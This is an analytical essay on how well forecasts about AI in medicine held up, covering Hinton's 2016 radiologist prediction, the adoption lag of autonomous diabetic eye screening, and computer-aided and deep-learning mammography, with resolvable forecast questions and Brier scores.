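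Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* gives this wording and names the event as that year's Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. Other quotations differ slightly. The New Republic has "within five years". *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a version that its author calls slightly paraphrased. It adds two reasons, that deep learning "can get a lot more experience" and that "we got plenty of radiologists already". The deadlines are the same in every version, and setting them at 30 November 2021 and 30 November 2026 allows the full five and ten years.

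### A prediction and a piece of advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates the prediction, which fell within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on many things outside that expertise. He describes the prediction as AI performing the diagnostic task with no need for a human to intervene.

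That is already stronger than what Hinton said, because "do better than radiologists" is a claim about capability, while AI doing the task without a human is a claim about use. Hinton has since given both versions. In an email reported by Lohr (2025) in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, he admitted that he had spoken too broadly, and wrote that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an interview a year later, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (Big Technology, 2026), he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years, and called it "a bad prediction". The two versions need separate questions because AI could read scans better than any radiologist while radiologists still read all of them.

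The advice to stop training radiologists implies a longer-term forecast about the workforce. A US doctor who began specialist training in 2017 would have finished in about 2022 and might then work for thirty years. The advice could therefore have been good even if demand for radiologists did not collapse until the 2030s.

### Questions that could have settled it

The LessWrong post proposes testing whether radiologists are completely replaceable by November 2026, leaving aside any legal requirement for a trained physician. A clairvoyant who knew only what actually happens would struggle to score this, because the answer depends on what hospitals would do under different laws. The questions below avoid that problem, and someone could fairly have written them in 2016. Four of them cover capability, because "better than radiologists" can mean at least four things.

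| Adoption stage | Question | By Nov 2021 | By Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: single finding | Has a published study found that a deep-learning system detects one named disease more accurately than a panel of radiologists? | Yes | Yes |
| Capability: one kind of scan | Has a published study found that a system covering at least 100 findings is more accurate than the median radiologist? | No | Yes |
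| Capability: hard cases | Has one system matched certified radiologists on a published set of at least 50 hard cases that includes X-rays, CT and MRI? | No | No |
| Capability: whole reports | Have radiologists, in a blind comparison on a hospital's full mix of scans, accepted AI reports as often as colleagues' reports? | No | No |
| Authorisation | Has the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised AI to issue final reports on X-rays, CT and MRI with no physician reading the images? | No | No |
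| Payment | Does Medicare pay for the reading of a radiology scan that no physician has read? | No | No |
| Use | Has AI alone read at least half of US scans for a full year, outside trials and pilots? | No | No |
| Benefit | Has a randomised trial found fewer deaths among patients whose scans AI read in place of a radiologist? | No | No |
| Effect on the workforce | Does the United States have at least 10% fewer radiologists than in 2015? | No | No |

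Lower thresholds would have changed several answers. In 2001, Medicare began paying radiologists extra for using an older kind of detection software on mammograms, so the answer to "Will Medicare pay for software that helps read scans?" would already have been yes when the question was written. Authorisation of at least one AI product for radiology was also an easy threshold to meet. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices, three-quarters of them for radiology.

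Almost all of these products assist a doctor. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a random sample of ten. A patient could not legally use any of them without a licensed clinician. Only one had a billing code, and a provider could use that code only in combination with human labour. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare still requires a licensed physician to perform the final read.

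The answer on use would be less certain if the question asked whether radiologists use AI at all. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites an estimate that 48% did in 2024. The share has probably passed half since then, but the 2024 estimate can't confirm that. It's also unclear what counts as "use". Lohr found that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses AI to measure kidneys and flag possible blood clots, but also to clean up images inside the scanners. Radiologists who read those images benefit from AI on every scan, but may not think of themselves as using it. Mousa also cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who were piloting or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

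Answering the question about benefit requires far more evidence than most research on AI in imaging provides. Studies usually report how accurately a system or a doctor reads a set of scans, but a large trial would need many years to show a reduction in deaths.

### Better than radiologists at what?

If the 2016 prediction is scored on a single disease, it came true within about a year. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Mousa. But radiologists look for anything that might be wrong, and most AI products detect only one kind of problem, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Some products also perform worse outside the hospital where they were trained, by as much as 20 percentage points.

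The answer for one kind of scan changed ten weeks before the final deadline. *RADAR*, published in *Science* in September 2026, describes a model that looks for 146 findings in 18 structures on abdominal CT scans. Developers at the Chinese company Alibaba, several hospitals and other institutions trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the doctors' reports on them. The news site Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that the model's average accuracy exceeded that of 23 of the 26 radiologists who took the same test. On nearly 40,000 real-world examinations it had an AUC of 0.913, which means it would rank a scan with a finding above one without it about 91% of the time. When radiologists worked with the model, their sensitivity (the share of disease they caught) rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by more than 30%.

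The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), contains 50 difficult cases from all over the body (24 CT scans, 13 X-rays and 13 MRI scans). Each has one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four certified radiologists, four trainees and five general AI models each gave one diagnosis per case, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 42%. Because the cases are deliberately hard, the 83% does not measure how often radiologists are right in ordinary work.

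Those results came out in September 2025. On 20 November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's new model had scored 51% on the same cases and averaged 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem. The test has only 50 cases, so at 51% the model led the trainees by just three points out of 50, but the rise from 30% took about three months.

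The second version has 200 cases and also tests whether readers know when they might be wrong. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro led the models on accuracy alone and came close to the radiologists.

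A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right 75% of the time to score 988.7 and 69% of the time to score 758. If rewards and penalties match at every level of confidence, though, the score is not proper, because a reader who is 60% sure would expect the most points from claiming full confidence, and one who is 40% sure from answering "I don't know". The score does reward abstaining when an answer would probably be wrong, and the researchers think several models would have done much better if they had guessed less.

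The hard-case question therefore resolves No on either measure, though only narrowly on accuracy. AI companies have released stronger models since that test, and one may already outperform radiologists, but the question requires a published result.

Whole reports are harder to judge because a report can be right about the main finding and still omit something that matters. In *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, the AI company Harrison.ai describes a 2026 study in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham assessed four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from the company's own system. An acceptance rate is not evidence that AI is better unless the same radiologists also grade colleagues' reports, since they would reject some of those too. Chest X-rays are also only part of what a hospital sends its radiologists, so this result doesn't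 meet the criteria in the table.

Even a clear win for AI on all four questions would leave some doubt about how it compares with radiologists in ordinary practice. Mousa mentions a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, whose accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. If test scores don't show which doctors are more accurate in practice, they may not be much better for comparing doctors with software.

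### Numbers, training places and pay

Even if every US hospital had taken Hinton's advice, the number of radiologists would not have started to fall until about 2021, because doctors already in training would have kept qualifying until then. According to the American College of Radiology, 2.5% of radiologists left the workforce in 2022. At that rate, five years without new graduates would shrink the workforce by about 12%, so a 10% fall is a reasonable threshold for 2026. The rate in 2014 was 1.1%, so someone writing the question in 2016 might have chosen 5% instead, but the question would still have resolved No.

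With a threshold of zero, the question "Are there fewer radiologists than in 2015?" would have resolved Yes in 2021 on the count by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), and almost certainly No on Medicare's. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The AAMC uses other records, and its *What's your specialty?* reports that radiology shrank by 2.4% between 2015 and 2021. Becker's ASC's *Number of active physicians by specialty* gives the AAMC's 2021 figure as 27,197, which implies about 27,900 in 2015. By 2024 the AAMC's count had recovered to 28,618, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*.

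Training places should react faster, because hospitals decide on them every year. Two threads on a student forum copy the official numbers for diagnostic radiology. *Radiology application/match data in past 5 years* gives 1,168 places for 2016, while *81 unfilled radiology spots this year* gives 1,133. Both give 1,090 for 2017, so places fell just after Hinton spoke. But the second thread also shows that places across all of radiology, including programmes for image-guided procedures, rose by 5.8% that year. In 2020 there were 1,146 diagnostic places, which is between the two figures for 2016.

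Figures from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, add up to 1,129 diagnostic radiology places in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, when programmes filled 98% of them. Including interventional radiology, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports 1,478 places, 5% more than the year before. However, the programme directors' association, APDR, reports 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023, possibly in part because some students believed the prediction.

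Falling pay is probably the best early sign of falling demand. The Effective Altruism Forum post points out that the limit on the supply of radiologists could keep their number steady even if hospitals wanted fewer, in which case pay would fall instead. But pay has risen: Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a later survey that puts it at $571,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), published six days before the ten-year deadline, described radiologists as still in demand.

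### Scoring the prediction

Hinton gave no probability, but his phrase "completely obvious" suggests about 95%. The scores below depend on that inference. At 95%, each question that resolves Yes gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a log score of −0.05, and each that resolves No gets 0.9025 and −3.00.

| Questions | Average Brier, 2021 | Average Brier, 2026 | Average log, 2021 | Average log, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
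| Four on capability | 0.68 | 0.45 | −2.26 | −1.52 |
| Five on other stages | 0.90 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| All nine | 0.80 | 0.70 | −2.67 | −2.34 |

Even on capability in 2026, where half the answers are Yes, Hinton scores worse than someone who said 50% every time (Brier score 0.25, log score −0.69), because a few misses at 95% are enough to make a forecaster's average score poor.

The scores in the 2021 column are too harsh. "It might be ten years" implies less confidence in the first deadline than in the second, and with a 70% forecast for 2021, each No would have a Brier score of 0.49. The answers are also correlated, because Medicare requires a physician's final read, which makes a No on both payment and use nearly certain.

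Whether the last five questions should count against Hinton depends on which prediction is being scored. He didn't mention Medicare or clinical trials, so the questions on payment and benefit test the popular version of his prediction, in which AI replaces radiologists. He did tell people to stop training radiologists, so the workforce question fairly applies to him. His 2025 clarification would limit the test to image analysis, but it came after the first deadline and doesn't settle which of the four meanings of "better" applies. His score is almost perfect under the easiest meaning and 0.90 on hard cases.

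### Why better image reading did not replace radiologists

John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton now says much the same. In the 2026 interview, he said he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

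Most radiologists do more. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Let *s* be the share of working time that goes on reading, *k* the factor by which AI speeds up reading, and *D* the growth in the number of scans. If the other work grows in step with the scans, the number of radiologists that hospitals need is multiplied by

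*D* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *s* = 0.36, AI that doubles reading speed cuts the number of radiologists needed to 82% of the earlier number. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With that growth, hospitals would need 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.03 times as many radiologists as before, a slight increase. Even if AI did all the reading, they would need 1.25 × 0.64 = 80% as many.

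The 36% is an old figure, and a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and spend almost all their time reading scans. If *s* is close to 1, doubling the reading speed cuts the need for radiologists to 63% of its earlier level, despite the growth in scans. The argument that reading is only one task among many therefore applies to some radiologists much more than to others.

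Faster reading may have caused some of the growth in scans. Hinton's first reason for having been wrong is that doctors order more scans when reading gets cheaper. This had happened before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. One hospital in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population also needs more scans, so lower costs don't explain all of the recent growth.

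Payment and liability keep a radiologist involved even where AI reads scans accurately. If Medicare won't pay for a scan without a physician's final read, a hospital that removes the physician loses the fee. It may also lose its malpractice coverage. Mousa quotes standard contracts that cover only diagnoses a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers fear that one faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once.

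People disagree about which of these reasons matters most, and the answer affects what we can learn from radiology about other jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that people in other occupations should be reassured, because radiologists' work looked easy to automate and they are thriving. The reply in the Effective Altruism Forum post is that radiologists are a poor test, because the law stops customers from using anything else. A commenter there suggested that the law may be strict partly because the products don't work well enough.

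The legal explanation seems incomplete. The rules require a physician to read each scan, but they don't stop one physician with AI from doing the work of two. If AI had raised productivity faster than demand grew, pay and vacancies should have fallen even under these rules, but both rose. The rules do block full replacement, which is what the popular version of the prediction was about.

### Early or wrong

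Hinton now says he was "way early". He told Big Technology that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few very tricky ones. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks he underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives a new date of about 2031, and without a new date, his claim that he was early could never be proved wrong.

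The capability results fit this reply fairly well. AI could beat a panel of radiologists on one disease in 2017 and most radiologists on a whole region of the body in 2026. On RadLE, its accuracy rose from far below that of trainees to nearly that of specialists in about a year. The reply would be stronger if a published study showed AI beating radiologists on hard cases, with confidence taken into account. It also needs evidence from outside the laboratory, starting with an FDA authorisation for AI to report a common type of scan without a radiologist and a Medicare payment for that report. After that, the share of scans that no radiologist reads would have to rise from close to zero to a majority.

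None of this would show that the advice was right but premature. To show that, pay and vacancies would have to fall while the number of scans kept rising. Hinton no longer predicts this. When asked whether there will be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know, and that they would go on doing other things.

The summed Brier score also penalizes forecasts that are too early. A forecaster who was certain of 2021 would score 10 if the event came in 2031. A medical student who avoided radiology because of the 2016 prediction would have missed a profession that, ten years later, can't fill its vacancies.

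## Diabetic eye screening: from published algorithm to billed service

AI is further along in diabetic eye screening than in radiology. In 2018 the FDA first authorised AI to do this screening without a doctor checking the result, and a billing code followed in 2021. Yet in 2023 the software screened fewer than one in a thousand people with diabetes in a large set of US health records. Whether this progress counts as fast or slow depends largely on which two events are used to measure the translation lag.

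Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Patients often notice nothing at first, but early treatment works well, so they need regular eye exams. About 40 million Americans need an exam every year and more than half miss it, according to Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. With AI screening, staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the retina, and software determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

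### From the first algorithms to a billing code

Researchers were automating diabetic eye screening well before deep learning. They had described Retinalyze, one of the earliest programs, by 2006, according to *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*. An early algorithm by Michael Abràmoff of the University of Iowa and colleagues caught 96.8% of the patients who needed a referral (its sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the others (its specificity). Their deep-learning version raised specificity to 87% without reducing sensitivity, according to *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*.

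The best-known paper came from a different group, Gulshan and colleagues at Google. In late 2016, they reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that a neural network had an AUC of 0.991, where 1 is perfect, on one set of images (Retinal Physician, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*).

IDx, a company that grew out of the Iowa research, then tested its product, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in ordinary clinics. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at ten primary care sites with 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer who didn't know the software's result took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a cross-sectional scan. Three expert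 readers in Wisconsin graded those images, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging the software.

IDx-DR had to reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% for more than mild retinopathy. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter standard and partly to photographs taken by novices. Ophthalmologists also missed many cases by that standard, catching 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies where they examined eyes directly.

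The FDA's own summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists 12 January 2018 as the date of the company's request for authorisation and 11 April 2018 as the date of the decision. *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the January date as the date of authorisation. But on 5 February, the University of Iowa (2018) carried an announcement that IDx had filed its request, which would make no sense if the FDA had already granted it.

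Several other organisations had to act before clinics could bill for the exam in the usual way. The American Diabetes Association first supported autonomous AI in its 2020 standards of care, and the body that runs quality measures for US health plans changed its wording so that an AI exam would count, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Medicare announced in August 2020 that it intended to cover the exam (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022, *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*). Billing code 92229, for retinal photographs that software reads on the spot, took effect on 1 January 2021.

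### Eight answers to "how long did it take?"

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First papers on IDx-DR's algorithm, about 2000 | FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | Almost 20 years |
| Google's *JAMA* paper, late 2016 | FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | About 1 year 4 months |
| IDx's request to the FDA, 12 January 2018 | FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | 3 months |
| Publication of the IDx-DR trial, 28 August 2018 | FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | −4½ months |
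| FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | Code 92229, 1 January 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Google's *JAMA* paper, late 2016 | Code 92229, 1 January 2021 | About 4 years |
| FDA authorisation, 11 April 2018 | AI screens half of the Americans who are due | More than 5 years 8 months (censored at the end of 2023) |
| Google's *JAMA* paper, late 2016 | Automated grading in Scotland's national programme, 2011 | About −5 years |

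The negative lags are correct. The FDA saw the trial data before the journal published them, and Scotland adopted an older kind of software. Both cases would cause problems in a data set that assumed publication always comes first.

The lag of 1 year 4 months is the most misleading, because its two events belong to different products. The FDA authorised the Iowa group's algorithm, not Google's, and the Iowa group had been publishing on it for almost two decades. A forecaster who took that lag as typical would expect a newly published algorithm to reach the market far too soon. The three-month lag leaves out every algorithm whose makers never applied. For a forecast about a new algorithm, the most useful lag starts with the first paper on that algorithm, and the forecaster also needs to know how many such algorithms never reached the market.

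### Claims and shares

Wu and colleagues counted 15,097 claims under code 92229 between January 2021 and the start of June 2023, and described the growth as exponential. They estimated that their database covers around 40% of US claims, so the national total might have been about 38,000, or 16,000 a year. The annual figure is about 0.04% of the 40 million people who need an annual exam. The estimate is rough because most people in the database have commercial insurance and the later months had more claims than average.

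Shah and colleagues used the records of 62 healthcare organisations. *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (Sylvia, 2024) reports that 3,440 of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes had an AI exam under the code. The rate in 2023 was 58.6 per 100,000 (0.06%), hardly above the earlier 58.0. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) divides the same 3,440 by 154,136 eye-imaging encounters and gets 2.2%. That share is almost forty times as high because it leaves out everyone who had no eye imaging, the people it is most important to reach with screening.

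Neither figure is quite the share of people due for screening. IDx-DR is only for patients with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and about 30% of people with diabetes have the condition. If all of them had been diagnosed, excluding them would raise the 2023 share from 0.06% to 0.08%. Counting only the half of the remaining patients who would otherwise miss their exam would raise it to about 0.17%. The records probably miss some exams, since they show eye imaging of any kind for only 4.2% of patients with diabetes. Even if they missed nine out of ten AI exams, the share of all eligible patients who had one would still be below 1%.

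The flat rate in one data set is hard to reconcile with the exponential growth in the other. More than 80% of the AI-screened patients in Shah's data lived in the South, so a few health systems may account for most of the total. A slowdown at one of them could hide growth elsewhere.

Other measures make the software look much more common, but they can be high even when almost no eligible patients get the exam. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have the software. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* places 92229 among Medicare's five most used AI codes between 2018 and 2023.

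### What slowed it down

Screening requires usable photographs, which can take extra time to get. In the pivotal trial, the software gave a result for 96.1% of patients whose reference images the experts could grade. But 23.6% of patients needed drops to widen their pupils, and about a fifth needed three retries. Cataracts also made good photographs harder to get. A research team can spare the extra time more easily than a busy family doctor's practice.

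The fee is also small. Wu and colleagues give a national Medicare rate of $45.36 for 2021, and Eyes On Eyecare put it at $40.28 by December 2025. When the code was new, Medicare rejected the payment values that an American Medical Association committee had recommended, and its regional contractors set lower ones, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. At the December 2025 rate, a practice that screened 200 Medicare patients a year would receive about $8,000 to cover the camera, the software and staff time. The original authorisation covered only one camera model. Parikh and Helmchen warned that paying for each use might lead doctors to overuse AI, but there is little sign of that in the 2023 figures.

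Under the FDA's instructions, a patient whom IDx-DR flags goes to an eye specialist, and one with no result needs a retest or a specialist. Of the 852 trial participants whose reference images the experts could grade, the software flagged 238 and gave no result for another 33, so 32% would have needed one of these follow-ups. The trial deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and without them the share would have been a little over a quarter. Of the 238 flags, 65 were false alarms.

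Unlike a specialist, IDx-DR doesn't treat retinopathy or look for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. It also can't take over monitoring patients who already have a diagnosis. One private insurer's policy, BlueChoice's *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, covers AI for screening but not for monitoring. The software replaces the specialist only for patients with a negative result, who come back for another test a year later.

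Many flagged patients never reach a specialist. In a non-randomised study of one US programme, 35.5% attended a follow-up within three months when AI helped with the grading, against 12% without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a randomised trial in Rwanda of 275 patients who needed referral. Of those given an immediate AI result, 51.5% took up the referral, against 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

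In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins and linked AI screening to more at-risk patients reaching eye care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes the findings as exploratory. They concern visits to a specialist and do not show whether fewer people lost their sight, which a health benefit would require.

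### Other countries

An early field study in Thailand had the same practical problems. Retinal Physician reports that a deep-learning system matched retina specialists during live screening at several sites, but rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. Bad lighting and weak internet connections contributed to this, and the system disrupted the clinics' routines.

Automated triage was much easier to introduce in Scotland, where a national screening programme already photographed patients and sent them to hospital when necessary. The software only had to take over one step, while an American practice has to arrange most of the other steps itself. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, five years before Google's paper. Its software, iGradingM, replaces the first human grader, and a person looks only at the images it flags. This has cut manual grading by more than 35%, according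 to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*. Singapore also uses AI nationally, alongside human graders, which saves 20% of screening costs according to an economic model.

But a national programme doesn't guarantee quick adoption. England's programme screens 2.2 million people a year, but had still not brought AI into routine grading when Retinal Physician reviewed the field in 2026. Researchers in England had tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits. The systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of patients who needed referral, and wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of those with no visible disease. Depending on the system, AI would remove between 26% and 77% of visits from the human graders' queue, so England has good reason to choose slowly.

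### A question for 2030

Nagy, Westlund and colleagues (2025) have registered a study of how many US adults with type 2 diabetes have their eyes screened in an office, by telemedicine or by AI. It covers 2021 to 2024, and anyone can reuse the code. They count years from the date each patient enters the study, so a question about 2030 would need calendar years instead.

> Will AI screen at least 1% of US adults who are due for diabetic eye screening in 2030? A person is due if they are aged 18 to 75 on 1 January 2030, have a diagnosis of diabetes but none of diabetic retinopathy before that date, and have health records for the whole year. A person counts as screened by AI if they have a claim under billing code 92229, or its official successor, for an exam in 2030. Claims marked as part of a clinical trial or pilot do not count, but those patients still count as due. The first public analysis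 to apply these definitions to at least 2 million people from at least 20 US healthcare organisations settles the question, and a share of 1.00% or higher means Yes. If no such analysis appears by 31 December 2031, the organiser will commission the same count from Medicare claims for people aged 65 to 75. If that count is not public by 31 December 2032, the question is void. The organiser names in advance three people who make no forecasts, and they settle disputes by majority vote. If the wording is unclear, they follow the question's purpose, which is to find out whether AI screening has spread beyond a few early adopters.

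The age range comes from a US quality measure described in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #117*. For patients without retinopathy, that measure also accepts an exam from the previous year. The question leaves out this allowance because, with it, a rise in ordinary eye exams in 2029 would shrink the total and push up the AI share. The question also won't count exams that clinics don't bill.

Waiting time alone gives much too high a chance that AI will screen half of those due by the end of 2030, whichever date the wait is counted from, because it leaves out how far use still has to rise. One rule of thumb treats the present as a random moment in the total wait, so that after *T* years without an event, the chance that it comes in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For a forecast starting at the end of 2023, the rule gives 7/(3 + 7) = 70% if the wait is counted from the billing code,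 55% if it is counted from the authorisation and 23% if it is counted from the first papers.

From 0.08% in 2023, use would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach 1% in 2030, double every year to reach 10%, or multiply by 2.5 every year to reach 50%. The rate in Shah's data rose by only 1%, and at that pace the 2030 share would still be below 0.1%. Wu's claims data are consistent with much faster growth. This case alone suggests a probability of around 15% that use reaches 1% of those due, 2% that it reaches 10%, and well under 1% that it reaches 50%. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports that in 2026 Aeye Health announced a wider rollout of its eye screening inside Epic, a widely used record system, which is one reason to raise these estimates. Claims data for 2024 and 2025 would be a better reason if they show that growth has sped up.

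## Breast cancer screening: use and benefit come apart

Radiologists have used two generations of software to help read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The first, computer-aided detection (CAD), reached most US screening within ten years of its authorisation, but large studies found that radiologists detected no more cancers with it. The second, which uses deep learning, helped radiologists in a large Swedish trial find more cancers with much less work, but Britain's National Health Service (NHS) only began its own trial in November 2026.

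### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they need a closer look. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 US radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). In 2002, Medicare raised its payment for mammograms read with CAD (some accounts date this to 2001). By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

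Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they used CAD and 87.3% when they didn't. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without), and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

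Because the study was observational, differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit. But 107 of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they caught a smaller share of cancers with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. One possible cause of the difference is that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer when the software hasn't marked it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two earlier studies by Fenton and colleagues with similar results. The first linked CAD to lower overall accuracy, and the second linked it to more recalls for further tests with no gain in sensitivity.

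CAD had looked better in laboratory tests of whether it could mark cancers on selected mammograms. In a clinic, nearly all of its marks are false alarms. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would raise sensitivity by 20%, or find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that one cancer.

Suppose that in 1998 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that radiologists would use CAD on at least half of Medicare's screening mammograms by 2010, and an 80% chance that large studies of ordinary practice would find that CAD improved detection. The first prediction came true and the second did not, so their Brier scores would be 0.04 and 0.64. The rise in use after 2002 should not have made the forecaster much more confident about detection, because clinics had a reason to adopt CAD whether or not it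 worked.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). Software is therefore attractive in Europe mainly because it could replace some of the second readings.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI. The AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

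*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

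Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily improve health, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due. They tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

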